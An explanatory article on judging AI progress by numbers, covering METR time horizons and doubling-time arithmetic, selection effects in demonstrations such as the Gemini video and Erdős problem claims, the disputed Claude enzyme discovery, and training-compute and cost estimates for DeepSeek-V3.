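# How to judge AI progress by numbers rather than anecdotes, and which metrics to track

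## What does it mean to say that an AI system is improving?

Measuring progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means recording what AI systems can do, and what goes into building them, regularly enough to compare one date with another. Most of these systems are large language models, which are networks trained on huge quantities of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell them as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents that work on a task alone for minutes or hours. They release new versions every few months, usually claiming that each is better than the last. "Better" may refer to a product, the network inside it, a test score or the speed of change, and evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others.

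### A moving object

A *model* is the trained network. A *harness* is the software around it, which provides its tools, memory and prompts and sets how many attempts it gets. A *system* is a model together with its harness, and it is what people use and what most tests measure. Someone who finds that a chatbot has improved since the spring has compared two systems. The improvement may come from a new model, from a harness that now lets the model run code, or from the developer using more computing time for each answer.

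Professional testers have the same trouble. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, ran most models in the same harness but modified it slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. When METR revised its test suite in January 2026, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer publicly available. Some, such as GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the harness, and some had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend. Old results therefore often can't be repeated under new conditions.

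AI systems now also help build their successors, so the systems whose progress we want to measure are partly causing it. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

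OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), divides research into inputs, process and outputs, which helps to separate cause from result. Inputs are the coding agents, data, human labour and computing power that go into research. The process is the work researchers do to turn those inputs into capabilities. Outputs are the improvements in what models can do. An *input metric* counts compute, money, time or staff, and an *output metric* measures what the finished system can do. The most common source of output metrics is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to test many systems. A well-known example is ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million pictures whose contents a program has to identify.

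Measures of the process are easy for a company to collect but can be hard to interpret. An earlier post in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the amount of code its teams write tracks research progress. When agents speed up some steps, the steps they cannot do take a larger share of the researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Doubling the amount of code therefore doubles progress only if a shortage of code was limiting it.

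### Level, rate and acceleration

A claim about AI progress can be about a level (a system can do a certain thing), a rate (systems gain so much a year), or an acceleration (the yearly gain has itself grown). People easily jump from a claim about a level to one about acceleration. They take a startling new result as a sign that progress is speeding up, when steady progress might have produced the same result by the same date.

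The evidence required goes up at each step. One measurement can support a level. A rate takes two, and they have to be comparable: the same tasks and scoring, with a similar harness and budget, or else the difference between them mixes a change in the model with a change in the test. An acceleration takes at least three, spread over time, because it compares one interval with another. If a system scores *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the two rates are

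(*x*₂ − *x*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁) and (*x*₃ − *x*₂) / (*t*₃ − *t*₂),

and the claim is that the second exceeds the first.

Three scores are the bare minimum for telling whether the rate of progress is changing. The middle score enters both rates, with opposite signs, so an error in it counts twice in the difference between them. Suppose the true scores in three successive years are 100, 110 and 120, but the middle test reads three points low. The measured gains are then 7 and 13, so progress appears to have nearly doubled in speed when the true rate was a steady ten points a year.

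Rates of improvement from different sources can also be hard to compare. OpenAI put the progress of frontier models at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, on its internal version of an index by the research institute Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's own figure is 14 points a year since late 2024, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The higher rate for the more recent period may reflect a small acceleration, but the two figures can't establish this because the periods overlap and the versions of the index may differ.

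METR made a better-formed claim in November 2026, after investigating how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. This claim names the earlier period and gives an error range. "Twice" compares the rates of progress in two periods, but it could easily be misread as meaning that the newest model is twice as good as an older one.

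### Logarithmic charts and doubling times

Much of the argument about acceleration is based on charts of the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's values: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

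On an ordinary chart, equal distances represent equal differences. If 12 hours is drawn 12 centimetres high, GPT-4 is less than a millimetre above the axis and the last two points rise steeply. Any quantity that grows exponentially, meaning by a constant percentage, looks flat for years and then seems to take off just before the present, no matter when the chart is drawn. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from ten to twenty, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. A steep line on this chart means fast progress, but progress is accelerating only if the line bends upward.

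The slope of the line is usually given as a doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles. If a quantity starts at *Q*₀ and doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it stands at *Q*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting *t* to 365 gives the conversion:

yearly factor = 2^(365/*d*)

| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 1.0 | 2 times |
| 207 days | 1.8 | 3.4 times |
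| 110 days | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 17 times |

The second row is close to METR's original estimate that time horizons double about every seven months. The last is METR's January 2026 figure for the period since 2024. The third is the doubling time implied by the title of a post on that update, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*. Shortening the doubling time from 110 to 89 days raises growth from 10 times a year to 17. Because *d* is in an exponent, small errors in a short doubling time become large errors in the yearly factor. An error of ten per cent either way on 207 days gives between 3.0 and 3.9 times a year, while the same error on 89 days gives between 13 and 24.

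The calculation can also be done in reverse, finding the doubling time from two measurements by dividing the time between them by the number of doublings, log₂(*x*₂/*x*₁). From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, which is 3.3 doublings, or one every 6.3 months. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, it grew fourfold in six months, or one doubling every three months. The pace of progress seems to have doubled.

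But Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even if the GPT-5 figure is exact, the low end implies a doubling time of about eight months, which is slower than before, and the high end implies about six weeks. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for an upper limit. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell from these results whether the apparent acceleration was real.

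We can know a rate of improvement more precisely than the levels it is calculated from. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, so the line on the logarithmic chart shifts up or down but keeps the same slope. An error that grows with the difficulty of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler names one possible error of this kind, that METR's harder tasks went to stronger human testers, but could not check it without more data.

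### What a testable claim contains

Readers can check a claim about progress if it specifies which system did the work, on which tasks, on what dates, with what budget and how much human help, and who measured the results.

A METR experiment described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric ...* comes close to the full form. Six AI models worked separately on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. They started from the 78th record, from March 2026. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 for computing and operating costs. Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Checks showed that the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were random noise.

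Reporting the same result as "AI can now speed up the training of AI" would be accurate, but it would leave out that the gain was around one per cent, in a contest whose entrants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024.

Leaving out any one of these items can change what a number means. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. But researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and according to Infobae, the company itself warned that a change in those choices may explain part of the rise. Human help matters as much. OpenAI found that in the six months before its September post, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. All these figures come from the agents' developer, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the measurements,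 but not to dismiss them.

### From describing progress to counting it

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, made an early attempt to collect such measurements across the whole field. It wanted to know which kinds of AI it should start to engage with on legal, political and safety grounds. At the launch in 2017, EFF said its staff had gathered results from blog posts, specialist websites, review articles and research papers. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), the resulting notebook, sorted this material into problems, metrics and measurements. A measurement was a score on a given metric by a particular project at a particular time, which is half of the testable form above. Most entries concerned programs built for one job, such as labelling photographs or playing Atari games. One problem the notebook listed as unsolved,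 under "generalisation", was solving all its other solved problems with a single system. EFF has not updated it since 2017 and keeps it online as an archive.

Stanford's AI Index followed in November 2017, using some data from EFF. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) separated the volume of activity ("how much"), such as conference attendance and venture investment, from technical performance ("how good"), an early version of the split between inputs and outputs. People still described AI's abilities without measuring them. In the announcement by Stanford News (2017), Yoav Shoham, one of the people behind the Index, remarked that computers lacked the common sense of a five-year-old, but he tied this to no task or score. The Index is still published, and according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026), its 2026 edition reports that frontier models outperformed human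 chemists on one chemistry benchmark but scored below 20% at replicating astrophysics research.

An annual volume is slow for a field where the leading model changes every few months. Epoch AI publishes benchmark results and the Epoch Capabilities Index throughout the year. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes growth trends in the index as very useful for detecting whether capabilities have begun to grow faster.

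Staff from another AI safety nonprofit left to found METR in 2023 to provide credible outside evaluations. Private philanthropy provides most of its funding, though AI companies give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express. METR maintains a page of time horizons and has added other measures, including the comparison of human and AI spending used in the speedrun experiment. Its capability update of 20 November 2026 is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

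## What can a demonstration or an anecdote show, and what can it not?

Most people form their view of AI progress from examples, such as a developer's video, a news story about a theorem, or a friend's account of a program that an agent wrote overnight. A *demonstration* is a chosen example of a system doing something, shown without the failures. An *anecdote* is usually one user's account of one occasion, and people can be wrong even about whether AI has made them faster. Both can be completely accurate and still mislead, because the audience has to guess what was left out.

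### Selection among attempts

Suppose a system succeeds at a task 5% of the time, and its developer runs it fifty times and publishes the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a system succeeds on 5% of attempts and its developer tries it 50 times, the chance of getting at least one success to show is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A system that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 90% chance of producing a success in a single try. Someone who sees one success without knowing how many attempts it took therefore has almost no way to tell whether the system usually fails or usually works.

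Anecdotes can make a system look more reliable than it is even when nobody cherry-picks. If a thousand people each try a task once on a system with a 1% success rate, about ten will succeed, and those ten are the most likely to post about it. Readers see their honest accounts but don't hear about the 990 or so failed attempts.

A second attempt can raise a model's score. In 2025 Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard maths problems, once through the web app and once through its own testing software. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight different ones, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Reporting the combined result would have raised the score from 13% to 17% with no change to the model.

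Selection also affects reported costs. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each. That estimate covers only the ten solved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five solutions from a different set of problems took over $220,000 of compute with the failures included, or about $44,000 each. The problems differed, and Epoch also required proofs that a computer could check, so selection doesn't explain the whole gap. But $200 is clearly not the expected cost of solving an open problem.

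### Editing, human help and the choice of task

On 6 December 2023 Google launched its Gemini models with a video called *Hands-on with Gemini*. In it, a person draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and makes hand gestures, while a voice comments fluently on each. Bloomberg reported the next day that Google had acknowledged making the video from still frames and written prompts, with no live conversation. The video's description said only that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers.

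Google published some of the actual prompts on its developer blog. In the video, the voice recognises rock, paper, scissors from three silent gestures. In the actual prompt, Gemini received pictures of all three gestures together, with a question about what the person was doing and a hint that it was a game. Gemini answered correctly, but the task was easier than the one viewers thought they were watching.

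Human help to an AI is harder to spot when an expert gives it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom discuss several complaints that the mathematician Terence Tao made in a 2026 lecture about announced AI results in mathematics. One is that the people behind these results are likely to be skilled mathematicians who have not published their prompts. A suggestion to try a certain technique may be most of a solution, and an outsider can't tell whether the AI was given one.

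The choice of task can also make a system look more capable than it is. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of mathematical problems, and the website erdosproblems.com lists 1,217, of which 652 were unsolved when Epoch AI made its announcement. The problems vary enormously, so "AI solves an Erdős problem" doesn't describe a fixed standard. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, says that many of those AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* raises the related question of how hard people had tried before, since a problem can stay open for fifty years either because everyone who tried it failed or because nobody looked at it.

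At the other extreme, an OpenAI model in May 2026 disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem with a long history of partial results. Bloom roughly estimated that by August AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of comparable quality.

### Answers retrieved and answers found

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers. Weil deleted the post. Finding a forgotten paper that uses different terminology is useful, and GPT-5 did it well, but it doesn't show whether the model can prove new theorems.

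Retrieval is much harder to check when the earlier work is unpublished. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), Anthropic credited its model with a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial system behind the best-known gene-editing tools. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes the search. Over 21 hours, 950 agents went through a DNA database and picked out 3,500 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic narrowed these to the 20 most compelling, and one agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase.

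Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had also shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript on the enzymes with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system.

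The dispute contains two questions, and Mestre has the better case on the first, whether the system was new. Seth Shipman, another specialist, confirmed that he had discussed the enzymes with Mestre for years, and the New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting Mestre's research. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic had already acknowledged earlier work on the enzyme itself and claimed only the pattern of repeats beside it. Mestre says his group had known about those repeats for more than a year.

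Outsiders can't tell whether Claude worked it out independently. NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's material, and Mestre accepts that it could be a coincidence. Claude could also have learned of the enzymes innocently. A company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application covering them in 2023, and applications normally become public after 18 months. This would explain the repeats only if the application described them. A useful test would be to give the same databases and instructions to a model trained before Mestre's group first shared the repeats with Claude. If that model also found them, the result could be explained without a leak. But Anthropic didn't publish the exact prompts, so nobody outside the company can run this test properly.

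### From one performance to general competence

Nobody has yet established what the enzymes do, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. People often go beyond the evidence on their own, too. When they see a system do one thing, they assume it can do everything else that a person with that ability could do.

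The classic case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a role he chose because a therapist can plausibly know nothing about the world and answer a statement with a question. The program looked for keywords in what the user typed, changed "my" to "your", and put the result into a template. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". People still confided in it. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.

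In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that researchers were misleading themselves with the names they gave their code. A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to prove. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 understood anything.

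The exercise still works on headlines. Described without the word "discovers", the enzyme result is that agents searched a large database and one flagged an unexplained pattern that biologists thought was worth following up. That is still impressive, but a reader of this version is less likely to assume that Claude can run a research programme.

### Turning the anecdote into a measurement

In August 2026 Bloom and Epoch AI tried to replace stories about Erdős problems with a count. Bloom chose the 68 open conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult. He required that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each conjecture is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which software checks every step, and a model has to prove or disprove it. Every model gets one attempt at each conjecture, in the same harness, with no human help or internet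 access. Each attempt is limited to $300 and 72 hours.

Epoch AI tested five models on the 68 problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch separately reported its further attempts with Astra, which used larger budgets and different settings. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), also includes solutions from anyone else, whether or not they used AI. Many of those come from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs.

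| What is counted | Conditions | Solved, of 68 | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, official run | One attempt each, $300 or 72 hours | 2 | About $20,000 |
| Astra, all of Epoch's attempts | Budgets, settings and number of attempts varied | 5 | Over $220,000 |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | Any method, with or without AI | 17 | Unknown |

Only the first row can be compared with another model's score. The second shows what can be achieved with more money and more attempts. The third shows that the problems are being solved quickly, but not how many attempts it took or what they cost.

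Because the rules were fixed in advance, Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the score a success that a company announcing a breakthrough would have had no reason to exclude. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, asks how tightly whole numbers can be packed if every subset of them must have a different sum. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about this during the official run, but at Astra's actual prices the attempt cost $405, which was more than the rules allowed.

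Two solutions against none is weak evidence that Astra is better than any one of the other models. If two successes fell at random between two equally good models, the same model would get both half the time. The repeated attempts are much stronger evidence. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts, six on problem 74 and four on problem 126, each for under $300, while the other four models tried each problem once and failed all eight times.

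In the formula for selection, *p* has to be the success rate on the particular task, because an average over many tasks exaggerates what repeated attempts achieve. In Adamczewski and Bloom's figures, 14 of 192 attempts on 61 of the conjectures succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance, those successes would have been spread over about a dozen problems. They fell on five, and ten of them were on just two, so success depended mostly on the problem. Repetition did help on problems 548 and 571, each of which Astra solved once in three attempts.

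The score probably understates the models' mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. OpenAI's result on the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on. The set also covers only the areas of mathematics that Erdős and Bloom like, and seven of its problems are about one kind of object, the Sidon set.

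### What examples do better than scores

A single example can settle some questions. The unit distance result refuted the claim that AI could not make a significant contribution to research mathematics, regardless of how many other problems the model failed to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls this kind of result "an existence proof". A chatbot's ridiculous mistake, by contrast, shows that it isn't always reliable, but not that it can't do the task.

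Sometimes the best of many attempts is what we want to know about. A mathematician with an automatic proof checker can run a system fifty times and keep the one proof that passes. An attacker trying to break into a computer may need to succeed only once. In these cases the important number is the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. It matters much less to someone who has to read fifty legal briefs to find the good one.

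Close study of an example can also show why a system failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to processors for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

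The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented servers that kept crashing. Their opening hypotheses resembled the authors' own first approaches. Someone who saw only the scores might guess instead that the agents had got lost in broken code. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected an endless loop of errors.

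The failure was in the agents' judgment. They dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. One settled on a method after five hours, though it had allowed 42 for exploration. When the agents reviewed their own drafts, they identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later found and never recommended acceptance. They needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unused.

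This matters for forecasting because agents that can't manage the engineering and agents that can't recognise a dead end need different improvements, even though they could get the same score. But two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. If the true acceptance rate were as high as 78%, both papers would still be rejected about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so it is less likely that one model or harness caused them. Developers have released stronger models since then.

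Reading outputs also helps when comparing an old model with a new one. A rise from 30% to 50% on a test could come from broad improvement or from one new skill that solves a batch of similar questions. Comparing the two models' answers to the same request shows what changed, which may be more informative than the difference between two scores whose units have no clear meaning. A system's work can be compared with a person's in the same way. For one of the papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent included no figures in the main text and cited 16 works, while the human authors included 15 figures and cited 52 works.

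Side-by-side samples are as easy to cherry-pick as any other demonstration, so whoever makes the comparison should choose the requests before seeing the answers, then show every result or a random selection. For messy, open-ended jobs, there may be little alternative to examples. Epoch AI expects much of the testing on such jobs to consist of repeated case studies, and cites Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates.

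### What a demonstration should disclose

Like any other claim about progress, a demonstration should come with its cost and the amount of human help. Its publisher should also state the number of attempts and who chose the task, and let an outsider rerun it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* shows that a company can supply much of this. Anthropic asked Claude to design proteins that would bind to 15 targets, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports success on 14. Anthropic says that over 20% of the designs worked, with a rate of up to 90% on some targets and zero on the worst. Many of the targets were standard ones with published success rates for comparison. Anthropic also linked to the opening prompt and described human involvement after that as minimal. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, but a full rerun would also have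 an outsider repeat the design work.

The account of human help should include anything people did after the run started. Kirgis and colleagues report that they fixed a bug in the harness, gave the agents an extra day, and asked for a more readable draft. The cost should include failed attempts, and the publisher should say whether the task was chosen before or after seeing the results. Outsiders need the harness and the exact tasks to repeat the run. Epoch AI has published both for its Erdős set, so anyone who doubts Astra's two solutions can repeat the official run for about $20,000.

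## What do compute, training time, spending and headcount measure?

Repeating Epoch AI's Erdős run is fairly cheap because the model already exists. Making a new model takes far more compute, along with money, time and researchers. These inputs are easier to measure than a model's ability, and developers commit to many of them long before the model is released. But a model's ability also depends on methods, and better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance.

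### Compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers often keep it secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods.

One is to count operations from the design of the model. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual approximation is

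training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Large training runs typically reach 30–50%, because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The peak speed depends on the type of chip and on how precisely it stores each number. The paper on MedBERT, a medical model, reports a week of training on one chip but leaves out the precision, which could change the estimate of training compute by a factor of four. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because utilisation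 is often a guess.

Each training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database has an error band meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The band is a factor of 3 in either direction if the developer reported the main details, 10 if some are ambiguous, and 31 if the estimate is mostly informed guesswork, as it is for GPT-4. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. At that rate, a factor of 31 in either direction equals more than two years of growth.

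### Checking the figures for DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, for outsiders to try both methods. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active at a time, so the formula should use 37 billion. Using all 671 billion would make the answer 18 times too high.

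DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Each trillion tokens took about 180,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), so Epoch AI calculates 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training, the main phase, when a model learns to predict text. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, company engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report about 250 billion operations per token and a utilisation of 39%, which implies a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second per chip.

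| Method | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek's own count per token | 250 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Hardware, 39% utilisation | 2.66 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.39 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Hardware, utilisation unknown | The same, with 0.3 to 0.5 | 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

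The standard formula gives a figure about a tenth lower than DeepSeek's count, mainly because it leaves out the operations that relate each token to the others in the text. The exact match at 3.7 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both results depend on DeepSeek's count. Utilisation is a count of operations divided by the number the chips could have done in the same time.

The chip-hours are a better check. Zhao and colleagues report a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which on 2,048 chips comes to 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the reported figure. Both numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is true. But the hardware limits how far a developer could understate its hours. If DeepSeek had claimed 400,000 chip-hours, its chips would have had to run at 2.6 times the peak speed in the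 table, which is impossible even with the faster, less precise arithmetic that DeepSeek used for part of the training.

### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek put the whole training of V3, including the stages after pre-training, at 2.788 million chip-hours. It assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The arithmetic is right, but DeepSeek didn't pay this amount in rent, because it mostly runs its own data centres. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, the estimate would be $8.4 million for the same compute.

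The sum also leaves out most of the cost of developing a model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that DeepSeek itself said it had excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The sum also excludes failed runs during this research, staff pay and hardware purchases.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, tried to estimate the missing part for SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. They believed that DeepSeek had about 150 employees and access to around 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. If these estimates are right, training V3 used less than 1% of the chip-hours the fleet could supply in a year.

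The $1.6 billion figure overstates the cost of V3, because the chips last for years and also serve users, train other models and help High-Flyer trade. The hourly rent already accounts for a share of the chips' purchase price, so adding that price to the rent would count the hardware twice. The true cost of developing V3 is between $5.6 million and the cost of the whole fleet, but outsiders don't have the records to give a more precise figure.

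The $5.6 million that many people took as the full price of a leading AI model did not cover the further training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, its new reasoning model. In late January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot overtook ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and on 27 January Nvidia lost $592.7 billion in market value, according to Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025). Kahn (2025), writing in Fortune that day, traced the panic to V3 and R1, which seemed to rival the best American models at a fraction of the training cost.

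It is a mistake to compare the cost of one training run with other companies' entire budgets. Patel and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but the company raised billions because it also had to pay for experiments, data and staff.

It is fairer to compare V3 with another single training run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained on about the same amount of text and took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out. Meta's H100 chips compute as fast as V3's H800s, but Llama needs about 2,450 billion operations per token, nearly ten times V3's 250 billion. Most of the difference therefore comes from V3 using only a small part of its network for each token. This was a large gain in efficiency, but investors who compared $5.6 million with budgets of billions saw a difference of hundreds of times.

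### Training time

Training time is how long a run lasts. V3's pre-training took 54 days. With ten times as many chips (20,480), the same methods and the same utilisation, DeepSeek could have finished in under six days. Training time would have fallen by 90% only because the cluster was bigger.

Chip-hours are a fairer measure than training time because they don't depend on how many chips share the work. They would be 2.66 million in both cases. If chip-hours fall while the type of chip stays the same, the developer has reduced the work or is using the chips better.

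Chip-hours are misleading when comparing training runs on different generations of chips. In 2020 OpenAI trained iGPT-L, one version of a program that completes pictures, in about 2,500 days of work on a single V100 chip, or 60,000 chip-hours. A V100's peak speed is 125 trillion operations per second, about an eighth of an H800's. The same training on H800s would take about 7,600 chip-hours at equal utilisation, and none of the reduction would come from better training methods. It is best to convert chip-hours to FLOP for this comparison.

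A developer that starts a two-year training run is mostly committed to the chips and methods it has on the first day, so a rival that starts a year later with better ones may finish a better model at the same time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* adds that competition between products encourages shorter runs. Once developers can no longer lengthen their runs, training compute can grow only as fast as their clusters do.

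### Better results from less training compute

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train. Each earlier GPT generation had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before. Another step of that size would have taken GPT-5 to about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

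Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how developers used their compute. Until recently, they used about 100 times as much for pre-training as for post-training, the later phase that shapes how a model uses what it has learned. Around September 2024, they found ways to get much more from post-training by teaching models to reason at length before answering. With these techniques, a developer could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

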